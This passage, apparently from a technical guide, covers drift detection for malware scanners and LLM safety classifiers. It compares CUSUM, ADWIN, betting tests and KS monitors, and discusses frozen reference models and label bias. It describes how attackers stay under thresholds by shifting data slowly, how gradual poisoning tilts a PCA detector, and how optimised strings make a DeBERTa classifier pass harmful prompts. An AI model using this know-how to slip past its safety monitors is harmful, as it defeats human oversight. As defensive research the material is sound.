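In Leong's simulations, accumulating evidence across scores let CUSUM detect smaller changes than a KS test on the latest 100 scores. Leong mixed a constant proportion of shifted scores into a stream of ordinary ones. The KS test needed 20% shifted scores to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 scores. At 12%, CUSUM detected the change in every stream after an average of 88 scores, while the KS test detected it in 55% of streams after an average of 1,421. The simulated scores came from a clipped normal distribution, which suits CUSUM. On a more realistic mixture of harmless prompts, CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not reconcile these results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

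**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, needs no normal average in advance. It works on values between 0 and 1, such as a yes-or-no feature, a model's scores or (with labels) its errors. The program adds each new value to a window and then tries dividing the window into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a cut-off, it signals a change and discards the older part. For parts of n₀ and n₁ values, with n values in all, the cut-off in ADWIN's basic version is

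√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm at each step. With δ = 0.01 and a window of 2,000 files split in half, the packed share has to change by 11.7 percentage points. With a million files, 0.63 points are enough. That is still about 19 times the standard error, because this formula makes no use of the fact that packed files are rare. Practical versions take the variance into account and react to smaller changes.

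ADWIN's guarantee assumes independent values and applies to each step separately, so it does not limit the number of false alarms over the life of the system. Each alarm also deletes the data from before the change, which anyone investigating an attack will want to see, so the operator should save a copy first.

**Betting tests**, which statisticians call test martingales, do limit false alarms over the whole life of the system. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new value, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In the version that Leong tested, the wealth W changes with each value x according to

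W(new) = W(old) × (1 + λ × (x − μ))

Here μ is the normal average and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing x. While nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, the operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

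For example, let x be 1 if a week's malicious share is above its long-run median and 0 if it is below, so that μ = 0.5, and let λ = 1. The wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a week above the median and by 0.5 after a week below it. Eight consecutive weeks above the median bring the wealth to 25.6 and raise the alarm. If there is one week below the median along the way, raising the alarm takes ten weeks above it. The operator can check after every week, or after every file if the bets are on files, and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

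The guarantee requires that nothing in the past helps predict the next value and that μ is the true average. Batches of similar files and seasonal patterns break the first condition. The second fails whenever the operator estimates μ from data. In Leong's simulations of 500-score streams, the false alarm rate was 0.0% to 0.8% with the true average and 1.0% to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. On much longer streams, even a tiny error in μ would matter, because a gambler who adapts the bets will eventually profit from it.

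That is the problem of significance and size again, because no scanner's packed share stays exactly constant. An operator can handle it by adding a margin to μ and betting only on increases. If the normal packed share is 2.95% and rises of up to 0.5 points are harmless, the gambler bets against 3.45%. The 5% limit then holds as long as each file's chance of being packed, given the files before it, is at most 3.45%.

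Long quiet periods can delay the alarm, because a gambler who has lost nearly everything needs a long time to recover after a real change. Leong's "scan martingale" runs 50 betting tests side by side, each with a different starting time, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches 1,000 instead of 20. With one setting shared by all four classifiers, its false alarm rate was at most 1% for each, while KS thresholds tuned to each classifier gave 2.0% to 9.5%. But it was much less sensitive for some of them. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 20%, it detected the shift in 13% of streams for the Llama Guard classifier, while the KS test detected it in 97%. The mathematical guarantee covers only 50 steps at a time, so the low false alarm rate over longer streams has been measured but not proved.

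### Fixed and sliding reference windows

A fixed reference window stays the same from week to week, while a sliding one moves forward with the data. Suppose the malicious share at the invented scanner rises 0.3 points a week, and the operator's threshold is 1 point.

| Week | Malicious share | Change from previous week | Change from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | | |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
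| 2 | 5.6% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6.2% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 12.8% | 0.3 | 7.8 |

Comparing each week with week 0 raises an alarm in week 4, but comparing it with the previous week never raises one. After half a year, the malicious share is more than two and a half times its initial level, and an operator who relied on the previous week has seen 26 normal reports.

With a longer sliding window, an attacker must move more slowly to go unnoticed, but can still do so. When each week is compared with the average of the previous 12, a rise of 0.3 points a week eventually produces a difference of 1.95 points, which triggers an alarm. A rise of 0.15 points a week never triggers one because the difference never exceeds 0.975 points, although the share reaches 8.9% after 26 weeks. An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can work out how fast the share can rise without triggering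 an alarm.

A fixed reference, by contrast, can cause false alarms because harmless change accumulates. If the share of a common file type drifts by 0.05 points a week, it will be more than 1 point from the reference by week 21 and may stay there permanently. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments in which harmless drift would break a test's assumptions. That is reasonable for harmless drift, but a rolling reference alone lets an attacker avoid detection by changing the data slowly enough.

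An operator under attack can compare new data with both the previous week, to catch sudden changes, and a fixed period, to catch slow ones. When the fixed reference becomes too old to be useful, the operator should explain the accumulated difference before replacing the reference, and keep the old one on file. Resetting the reference automatically at each weekly retraining turns it into a sliding one.

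A fixed reference also needs enough data, because chance errors in it affect every later comparison. Leong ran the same KS detector with references of 100 and 500 scores on streams in which the share of shifted scores rose gradually to 30%. The detector caught the shift in four of ten streams with the smaller reference and in all ten with the larger one, which allowed a threshold of 0.187 instead of 0.292. Leong had first claimed that a betting test outperformed KS on these streams, but withdrew the claim after finding that the betting test had used more reference data.

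### Poisoning the detector slowly

When a detector retrains itself on recent data, its reference shifts with that data. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the classic study of gradual poisoning, shows how an attacker can exploit this.

Their target was a detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network, which carries data between cities. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data varies most. Four directions captured most of the normal variation in traffic across the network's links. The detector subtracted the part of the traffic that lay along those directions and raised an alarm if too much was left over. It relearned the directions each week from the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged.

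The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route without setting off the alarm. Beforehand, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route in uneven amounts. This increases the variance on that route, and because PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, one of them tilts towards the route. When the flood comes, the detector treats much of it as normal variation and has little left to flag.

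In a "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. The detector accepts the first week's chaff and is retrained on it. The retrained detector accepts slightly more, so the following week's larger amount also gets through and enters the next training set.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), the detector missed 4% of the floods without poisoning. An attacker who increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 10% for a single week raised this to 24%. With the gradual method, growth of 5% a week for three weeks (about 16% in total if it compounds) gave him a 50% chance of evading detection. In the 2009 paper, an attacker who knew the current and future traffic on every link needed about 30% extra traffic to reach a miss rate of 90% within a single week. Rubinstein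 and colleagues thought that much extra traffic would probably expose him.

The test of the gradual attack used simulated traffic with the same underlying pattern every week. Six months of real traffic were available from Abilene, an American research network, but that traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next even without an attacker. The detector therefore failed on what should have been an easy case. The test does not show how the attack would fare on real traffic, where ordinary change might hide the chaff the attacker adds or disrupt the attacker's plan.

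The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, uses statistics that a few extreme values can't move. It looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. It also sets the alarm threshold from the median and median absolute deviation of the leftover traffic, using a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a normal one. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the resulting model, which also rejected more of the poisoned training data. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as the original.

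A median resists contamination only while most of the data is clean. In a 12-week training window, a few weeks of chaff on one route leave most of the data clean, but a year of slow change eventually affects every week. Robust statistics can therefore complement a fixed reference but cannot replace it.

Gradual poisoning doesn't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on attack detectors for industrial control systems. These detectors learn to reproduce normal sensor signals and flag those they reproduce badly. The poisoned signals moved step by step from the normal signal towards the one the attacker wanted to hide. At one of the locations tested, neither of two poisoning methods could hide a significant attack from detectors that modelled many short, overlapping stretches of the signal. Each poisoned value appears in several of these stretches, which may be why it was harder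 to find one the detector accepted.

Attackers can also target malware drift detectors. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) treat these attacks as a separate problem because the detectors differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique. An operator should not assume that a drift detector is safe just because attackers seem interested only in the classifier.

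### A large test on safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment checked how such alarms perform by running a KS monitor on four safety classifiers. Two were small classifiers based on the DeBERTa model, and two were larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones, which were mostly harmful. The five kinds of shift included paraphrases, prompts in Singlish, and prompts containing a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier. Leong ran every combination of classifier and shift with 20 random seeds and with windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

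The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. Leong counted a run as a success only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. With the shorter window, successful alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. None of the 106 failures was a missed shift, because the monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In each failure, it raised the alarm too early or also raised one on the matching harmless stream, so the thresholds needed more work than the statistic did.

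The classifiers also differed too much for a single setting to suit them all. The monitors for the two small classifiers detected paraphrases after about 28 to 35 prompts, while those for the two large ones took 70 to 86. The order changed with the optimised strings, which Llama Guard's monitor detected faster than the main DeBERTa classifier's monitor did.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on which harmless data Leong used. For the main DeBERTa classifier, the rate was 4.3% when the harmless prompts resembled those used to set the threshold. With prompts from five kinds of source, including creative writing and code, it rose to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed prompts brought it down to 2.6%. A malware scanner whose thresholds come from one customer's files would probably also raise more false alarms on other customers' files.

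These results come from a preprint by a single author, who constructed the shifts. Switching from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones is an abrupt change that should alter a classifier's scores, and the experiment did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. One kind of shift hid harmful text inside long harmless passages, but the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so in two-thirds of those examples the monitor was reacting to harmless text alone. The harmless streams used to check for false alarms also overlapped with those used to set the thresholds, so the true false-alarm rates may be higher than reported.

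In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real evasion attack, Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts to the monitors. Each prompt contained an optimised string that had made DeBERTa score it as safe. DeBERTa's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts had the same low scores as harmless ones. Llama Guard gave most of them high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

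## Separate the effect of retraining from change in the data

Suppose the invented scanner flags 5.0% of files in one week and 5.1% eight weeks later, after the operator has replaced the model eight times. The alert rate depends on both the model and the files, so a large change in one may have offset the effect of a large change in the other.

Retraining alone can change the alert rate a lot. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of Android malware classifier twice on apps from 2014. Malware made up about 10% of one training set and, after they removed benign apps, 55% of the other. When they ran both classifiers on the same apps from the next four years, the one trained on more malware raised 11,694 more alerts, 8,852 of them false. An operator who made this change and looked only at the alert rate could easily mistake the increase for a wave of malware.

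### Run an old model on new data

A frozen reference model is an old model that the operator keeps unchanged and runs on new data, so that changes in its output reflect changes in the data. In the example, the old model flags 5.0% of the old week's files and 4.2% of the new week's. The new model flags 5.1% of the new week's files. The change in the alert rate then splits into two parts:

total change = data effect + model effect

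5.1 − 5.0 = (4.2 − 5.0) + (5.1 − 4.2)

+0.1 = −0.8 + 0.9

Without retraining, the scanner would have raised 8,000 fewer alerts in the new week than in the old one. The drop could come from less malware, malware the old model no longer recognises, or benign files that cause fewer false alarms.

The files on which the old and new models disagree can help separate the effect of retraining from change in the data, which the alert rate can't do. Suppose both models flag 38,000 of the new week's files, only the new model flags another 13,000, and only the old model flags another 4,000. Experts can check a random sample of each group. If most of the 13,000 are malicious, the malware has probably changed and the new model has learned to detect it. The 4,000 may be old false alarms that retraining has fixed. They may also be malware that the new model has learned to treat as benign, because similar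 files entered the training set labeled as benign.

The old week has to come after the old model's training data. Models usually do better on files they trained on, so using those files as the old week could produce a data effect even if the data had not changed.

The operator could also run the new model on the old week. Suppose it flags 5.3% of those files. Measured with the new model, the data effect is 5.1 − 5.3, or −0.2 points, and the model effect is 5.3 − 5.0, or +0.3. The total is still +0.1, but the split is different because the new model has adapted to the new files. The old model's figure of −0.8 is more useful for detecting drift. The new model's figure is also suspect because its 12-week training set includes the old week.

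Freezing a model means keeping everything between the raw file and the verdict, including the feature extractor, feature scaling and alert threshold. Each model also needs its own scaling. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López et al., 2026) compared retrained network intrusion detectors with the models they would replace. When the retrained models had to use the old model's preprocessing, replacing the old model looked more harmful than it was. Under full drift, the average harm disappeared once each new model had its own preprocessing.

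The size of the training set also affects the result. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues raised the new models' training data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class under gradual drift, the result of switching improved by 0.38 to 1.67 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on attacks and on benign traffic), depending on the dataset. Some of the +0.9 at the invented scanner could therefore come from a larger training set, and some from a new threshold, rather than from anything the model learned about recent malware.

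*Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race* (Black Hat, 2018) describes a technique that uses trained models to measure drift in malware as old campaigns end and new ones begin. However, a frozen model responds only to features it learned to use, so its alert rate may stay the same when a new kind of malware appears that it scores as benign. It makes sense to keep one frozen model from a fixed date and another from just before the latest retraining, and to run the statistics on raw features as well.

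### Training period against test period

With mature labels, the operator can extend the comparison to many models and periods. Each row of the table below is a model, each column is a test period, and each cell gives the share of malware caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The figures are invented. Where a model's training period matches the test period, the test files were held out of training.

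| Model trained on | Tested on quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 95% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| Quarter 2 | 92% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Quarter 3 | 84% | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| Quarter 4 | 73% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

The top row shows decay, as the quarter 1 model's score falls from 95% to 74% on newer files. The last column shows recovery, as models with newer training data catch more of quarter 4's malware. The realistic score for quarter 4 is the 88% just above the bottom of that column, because the model that scored 95% was trained on the whole of quarter 4 and could not have existed until the quarter was over.

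The first column shows forgetting. The model from quarter 4 catches only 73% of the malware from quarter 1, although an earlier model caught 95%. This is a risk for the invented scanner, which drops files from its training set after 12 weeks. An attacker who notices could send old malware again.

The table can also help locate a fault. If every model does badly on quarter 3, the likely cause is a problem with that quarter's files or labels. If the model trained on quarter 3 does badly in every column, its training set is the first thing to check. Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing periods within a row, because some periods are harder than others for any model.

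*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* fills in a table of this kind with Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven types of classifier. It compares models tested on their own year, models tested on later years, and models retrained on all the data so far. As the gap between training and testing grew, accuracy fell both on unaltered apps and on apps whose features the researchers had altered to evade detection. Retraining on all past data reduced both losses but did not eliminate them. The study also includes versions that hold the cumulative training set at a fixed size, because otherwise the benefit of newer data would be hard to separate from the benefit of more data.

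The table depends on accurate dates. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) tried to use the contents of Windows files in EMBER2024 to predict when each file first appeared. The errors were as long as a substantial part of the dataset's collection period, and none of the models could put the files in a useful chronological order. An operator who doesn't record arrival times can't expect to reconstruct them later with a model.

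### How random splits flatter malware classifiers

Researchers long tested malware classifiers by splitting a dataset at random, which gives only the diagonal of the table. In 2013, Kantchelian and colleagues argued that evaluations should respect the order in which files appear and avoid random cross-validation, in which each part of a shuffled dataset serves once as the test set. According to Baqazi's slides, they split their data in mid-April, with 60,000 malicious files on each side, and trained support vector machines (classifiers that look for a boundary between two classes) with a false positive rate below 1%. In another experiment, they kept the most recent files as a fixed test set.

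The original *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) did the most to measure the problem. It tested three Android malware classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning just over three years. The 2024 version by Kan and colleagues uses 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware, and concentrates on two classifiers, Drebin (a support vector machine) and DeepDrebin (a neural network that uses the same features).

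| Evaluation, with 10% malware in training and testing | Drebin's F1 score | DeepDrebin's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Random splits raise the score because malware comes in families. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every test-set family in the training set, whereas a deployed classifier is applied to families that did not exist when it was trained. The share of malware also affects the score. With random splits and 90% malware in the training and test sets, both classifiers scored 0.98, but malware makes up closer to 10% of real Android apps.

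Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files. In each test period, the malicious and benign files must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in real use.

If the malicious and benign files come from different periods, the classifier can learn the date instead of the threat. For example, if all the benign apps are newer, it can treat the use of a recently introduced Android function as a sign of safety. A retraining loop can create this problem unintentionally, because vendors take time to recognise malware, so the files labelled malicious may be older on average than those labelled benign.

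To summarise decay in one number, Kan and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). For a score f measured in N successive months,

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ ½ (f(k) + f(k + 1)), summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. Over the 48 test months, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's was 0.49. DeepDrebin was slightly ahead over the first two years (0.64 against 0.61), consistent with the 2018 version's suggestion that deep learning held up better over time, but the advantage had gone by the end of the fourth year.

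This kind of average hides an uneven decline. Drebin's AUT over three-month periods started at 0.75 and fell to 0.31 at the start of the third year. Late in the fourth year it was back up to 0.55, and then it dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. Nobody had retrained the classifier, so the recovery must have come from a change in the test data. An operator who retrained just before such a rise would probably attribute it to the new model.

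Time-ordered tests have their own weaknesses. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) discuss "lucky" splits, in which the score depends partly on the dates the researcher happened to choose. Testing at several split dates is an easy precaution against this. They also found striking differences in performance between two Android datasets that cover the same period.

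### Alarms based on the model's errors

DDM (drift detection method) raises an alarm when a classifier's error rate climbs well above its lowest past value. It tracks the error rate p over all the files labelled so far and its standard error s, and stores their values from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm at p_min + 3s_min.

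Suppose the classifier has made errors on 2% of its first 10,000 files. Then s is 0.14 points, and the alarm level is 2.42%. If the error rate on new files doubles to 4%, the alarm comes after about 1,650 more files. If the same change comes after a million files, the alarm takes about 14,000 more, because p averages over the whole history and a longer history dilutes the new errors more.

EDDM, the early drift detection method, counts the files between one error and the next, which is meant to make it more sensitive to gradual change. Errors are 50 files apart on average at an error rate of 2%, and 25 apart at 4%. EDDM adds twice the standard deviation of these gaps to their mean and stores the largest total so far. It issues a warning when the current total falls below 95% of that maximum and an alarm when it falls below 90%.

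Both methods need a stream of correct labels soon after the files arrive. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* gives this as the reason that error-based methods are of limited use for malware. The total error rate can also hide an attack. If the invented scanner misses 5,000 more malicious files but raises 5,000 fewer false alarms, p does not change. It is therefore better to run one detector on malicious files and another on benign ones.

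Retraining makes the minimum error rate stored by DDM obsolete. If the operator keeps it, a worse model triggers an alarm when the data has not changed, and a better model can hide real drift. If the operator resets it, DDM has to build a new baseline from the new model's errors, and with weekly retraining that model may be replaced before its labels arrive. Running DDM on the errors of a frozen model avoids the resets, but the labels still arrive just as late.

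### Transcend's conformal scores

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) developed *Transcend* to recognise an ageing model before its accuracy falls, without labels for the new files. They tested it on Android and Windows malware.

The method starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual a file is for a given class. For a classifier that outputs a probability of malware, a simple choice for the malicious class is one minus that probability. The operator computes this score for a calibration set of labelled files. When the model classifies a new file as malicious, the file's p-value is the share of malicious calibration files that are at least as unusual.

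For example, if 30 of 1,000 malicious calibration files have a nonconformity score at least as high as a new file's, the new file's p-value is 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.05, the system would reject the model's verdict and might send the file to an expert. Even if new files resemble the calibration files, about 5% fall below that cut-off. At the invented scanner that is 50,000 files a week, far too many to review. The rejection rate is still useful, because a rise from 5% to 8% would suggest that the files have changed.

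The method needs no labels for new files, but it does need them for the calibration set, and wrong labels there distort the p-values. Like classifier confidence, the method is weak against evasion, because a malicious file that resembles ordinary benign software gets a high p-value for the benign class.

Each retraining changes the nonconformity scores, so the operator has to recalibrate. If the new calibration set includes recent files, the rejection rate will probably fall even if the drift continues, because the drifted files now count as normal. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes a design that avoids this by fixing the calibration set and the alarm thresholds before testing begins. The design uses conformal rejection to flag individual files and separate distribution tests to flag whole weeks. In a system that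 does retrain, the operator can get a comparable series by keeping an old model and its calibration set.

### Comparing rules learned in successive windows

The operator can also use retraining to measure drift, by training a simple model on each window of data and looking at how its rules change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* tested this in April 2026 on the six largest families of Windows malware in EMBER2024, which have between 25,296 and 174,466 samples each.

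The researchers cut the 2,568 features to 10 and trained a small decision tree on each two-month window. Every path through the tree is a rule, such as "if the entropy is above 6 and the file imports a certain library, it belongs to this family". They weighted each feature by how often the rules use it. A rule with two conditions on entropy and one on imports adds 2/3 to the weight of entropy and 1/3 to the weight of imports. They then compared the weights from successive windows and checked whether the differences predicted the change in accuracy in the next window.

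For trees that separated one family from benign files, rule changes were mostly not followed by a loss of accuracy. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four families, but for wacatac it fell to 60% in the middle of the year. The Spearman correlation between the size of the rule change and the next change in accuracy was 0.8 for wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (both always rise together), so an alarm based on the size of the rule change would have meant opposite things for the two families.

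The results were better for trees that separated two related families. The correlation between the similarity of the rules and the next change in accuracy averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 across the six families. The rejection rate of Transcendent, a later version of Transcend, had a lower average correlation with that change, 0.23 in the better of two configurations. Transcendent did well on some of the pairs where rule comparison did badly, so the two may be worth combining.

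These correlations rest on few windows, and 0.42 is the result for the best of several measures. The method also did worse at separating malware from benign files, which is a malware scanner's main task. The windows are uncertain because they are based on the compile date stored in each file. The researchers removed about 10% of samples with implausible dates, but Raff and Kapoor found substantial disagreement between compile dates and first-seen dates in the same dataset, for both benign and malicious files. Some software tools replace the compile date so that the same code always produces an identical file.

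Rule comparison needs labels for every window, and family labels if it works on pairs of families. A change in labelling will therefore change the rules too. The rules can also change by chance, because small changes in the training data often change a decision tree a lot. Training two trees on random halves of the same window would show how much the rules differ without drift.

### When another model supplies the features

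Many safety classifiers are small models whose input is an embedding of the prompt, a list of several hundred or more numbers produced by a language model. If the operator updates the language model, the classifier's inputs change even if users keep sending the same prompts.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models. They then perturbed the embeddings without changing the classifiers. The AUC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a monitor that tracked it could easily have missed the failure. The classifiers made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8.

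However, Sahoo and colleagues simulated the updates by adding noise to the embeddings or rotating them, rather than testing a real new version of a model. The noise was also larger than they suggest. They describe noise of size 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but their formula adds random noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total noise has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

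One of the study's tests adds the same small vector to every embedding. In a linear classifier, this shifts every score by nearly the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC should hardly change. The study reports a collapse in this test too, which is hard to explain. It is therefore poor evidence about how small an update can break a classifier.

The risk exists regardless of those numbers, because a classifier's weights refer to particular positions in the embedding and a new language model may use those positions for something else. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update of the model and checking it on labelled data. An operator can keep a fixed set of labelled prompts and run it through the old and new systems before switching. Since the prompts are the same, any difference in the results comes from the update.

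The frozen-model calculation then needs an extra step. Suppose a jailbreak detector flags 2.0% of old prompts:

| System | Prompts | Flagged | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old embeddings, old classifier | Old | 2.0% | |
| Old embeddings, old classifier | New | 2.3% | +0.3, from the data |
| New embeddings, old classifier | New | 0.9% | −1.4, from the embeddings |
| New embeddings, new classifier | New | 2.4% | +1.5, from retraining the classifier |

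The comparison in the second row requires the old language model. If an outside supplier may withdraw that model, the operator has to make the comparison while both versions are still available.

### Blocked files have no independent labels

All comparisons of accuracy have a further problem when the model's output determines which items get labels. If a spam filter deletes a legitimate message, nobody sees it to report the mistake. If a scanner blocks a file, the file never runs on a customer's computer, where its behavior might have shown whether it was harmful.

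If the operator leaves blocked files out of the data, the next training set lacks the malware that the current model detects best, and the next model may no longer detect it. If the operator labels them malicious because the scanner blocked them, the scanner's mistakes become training labels. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1,000 benign installers a week. After 12 weeks, the training set contains 12,000 benign files with malicious labels, and each new model learns to repeat the error.

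Such labels also bias the comparison with a frozen model in favor of the deployed model. Whenever the deployed model blocks a file that the frozen model would pass, the label agrees with the deployed model by construction.

The remedy is to label a small random sample of all items, regardless of how the model classified them. The operator need not release a blocked file to do this. An expert can examine the file or run it in a sandbox, and the operator can test a jailbreak prompt on a closed system. Labellers shouldn't see the model's scores, and attackers shouldn't be able to predict which items will be chosen.

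At the invented scanner, reviewing 80 random files a day gave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on one week's detection rate. Pooling 12 weeks narrows it to about 3. The operator can run any model on all 12 weeks of reviewed files, because no model influenced which files were chosen. If a model trained on some of those files, the operator should exclude them when measuring that model's detection rate.

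If the operator reviews a purely random sample, most of the files reviewed will be obviously benign. The operator can review doubtful files more often, as long as every file has some chance of selection and the system records that chance. The operator then weights each reviewed file by the inverse of its chance, so a file with a 1% chance counts as 100 files and one with a 10% chance counts as 10. Files that the model confidently passes need a chance well above zero, because a successful evasion looks exactly like them.

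## Tell an attack from ordinary change

An alarm shows that the data has changed, but not who changed it or why. In the earlier examples, packed files at the invented scanner rose from 29,500 a week to about 49,000 either because attackers doubled their output or because the packer-recognition tool was updated. A software company could cause the same rise by releasing a packed installer that 20,000 customers send in one week.

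More statistics would separate those three causes, but some causes look identical in any statistic. If malware authors drop a packer, the data is the same whether they did it to get past the scanner or because the packer stopped working on a new version of Windows. To tell such causes apart, the operator needs other evidence, such as the dates of model releases, the history of a source and the files themselves.

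Sethi and Kantardzic list three traits that distinguish evasion from other drift. Only malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed model, and it lowers that model's accuracy. An operator can check for all three, after first making sure that the change is real:

1. Rule out changes in the pipeline and the labels.
2. Find the slices that moved.
3. See whether the malicious or the benign class moved.
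4. Check whether the change follows model releases.
5. Check whether malicious items are moving towards the decision boundary, which separates what the model flags from what it passes.
6. Inspect individual items.

The early checks are cheap, and they leave less data for the expensive ones.

### Rule out the operator's own changes

The operator runs the current feature extractor on the stored files from the reference week. If it now also finds 48,500 packed files in that week, the extractor update explains the alarm. The operator also compares labels of equal age, looks for a jump in missing values, and checks whether anyone has changed the labelling rule or the list of data feeds.

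A change in how people choose the data can look like an attack. In *Is It Overkill?* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Windows files from early 2017 in the public EMBER dataset and tested it on later months. Its F1 score fell by 17% at the beginning of 2018. EMBER's creators had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect in the 2018 data, but anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that malware authors had found a new technique. An operator can cause the same drop by adding a feed that specialises in difficult samples.

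### Find the slices that moved

The share of packed files can rise because one source sends more files than before, or because the files from that source are different. Let w be a slice's share of all files and p the packed share within it, with w′ and p′ for the current week. The change in the overall packed share is then

Σ (w′ − w) × p + Σ w′ × (p′ − p)

The first sum is the effect of the mix of sources and the second is the effect of changes within them.

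Suppose the scanner's business customers send 800,000 files, of which 2% are packed, and its public upload form receives 200,000, of which 6.75% are packed. That makes 29,500 packed files. If the form's traffic grows to 300,000 while the business customers' falls to 700,000, the total rises to 34,250 even though neither slice has changed internally. The total would also be 34,250 if traffic stayed the same and the packed share at the form rose to 9.125%. In the first case more files come through the form, and in the second the uploads themselves are different. (The first case may still be an attack, since a flood of familiar malware through the form would look like that.)

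### See which class moved

In the second case, packed files at the form rise from 13,500 to 18,250. Experts review 200 randomly chosen packed files from each week and find that 60% were malicious in the earlier week and 70% in the later week. The number of malicious packed files has therefore risen from about 8,100 to 12,775, while the number of benign ones has stayed near 5,400. The estimated rise of 4,675 has a margin of error of about 1,500 either way, so malicious files clearly increased. At 80 reviews a day, the 400 reviews take five days.

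A class can change a lot without hurting the model, so the operator also needs to know which change made the model worse. Chow, Kan and colleagues, in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), developed a way to find this out after the fact. They used Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and kept the five largest of 177 malware families. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months, then split each later month in half. They used one half for testing and added apps from the other half to the training data of two "oracle" models, so called because they learn from data no real model would have had yet. One oracle received both the malicious and benign apps, and the other only the malicious ones.

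If the first oracle outperforms the original model, the original lacked information about that month. If the two oracles do equally well, the missing information was about malware. Chow and colleagues found almost no difference between the oracles, so changes in benign apps contributed little to the decline.

They then picked the three months in which the original model fell behind the first oracle most abruptly, and checked which families the oracle caught and the original missed. These were Airpush in month 25, and both Airpush and Dnotua in months 31 and 52. Dnotua did not appear in the first six months of data. When they added early Dnotua samples to the original training set, detection in later months improved greatly, although some drops remained.

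A family can be hard to detect because it is new or because it changes. To separate the two causes, Chow and colleagues trained a classifier on the first six months of each family alone and tested it on that family's later samples. It caught 100% of later Revmob apps, 98.7% of Dnotua, 84.0% of Dowgin, 51.4% of Airpush and 36.8% of Kuguo. Dnotua was therefore hard to detect only because it was new, while Airpush had changed. The reason for the low Kuguo figure is less clear, because a classifier trained only on Dowgin caught 93.7% of the Kuguo apps. The early Kuguo samples may have been too few or too unusual to learn from.

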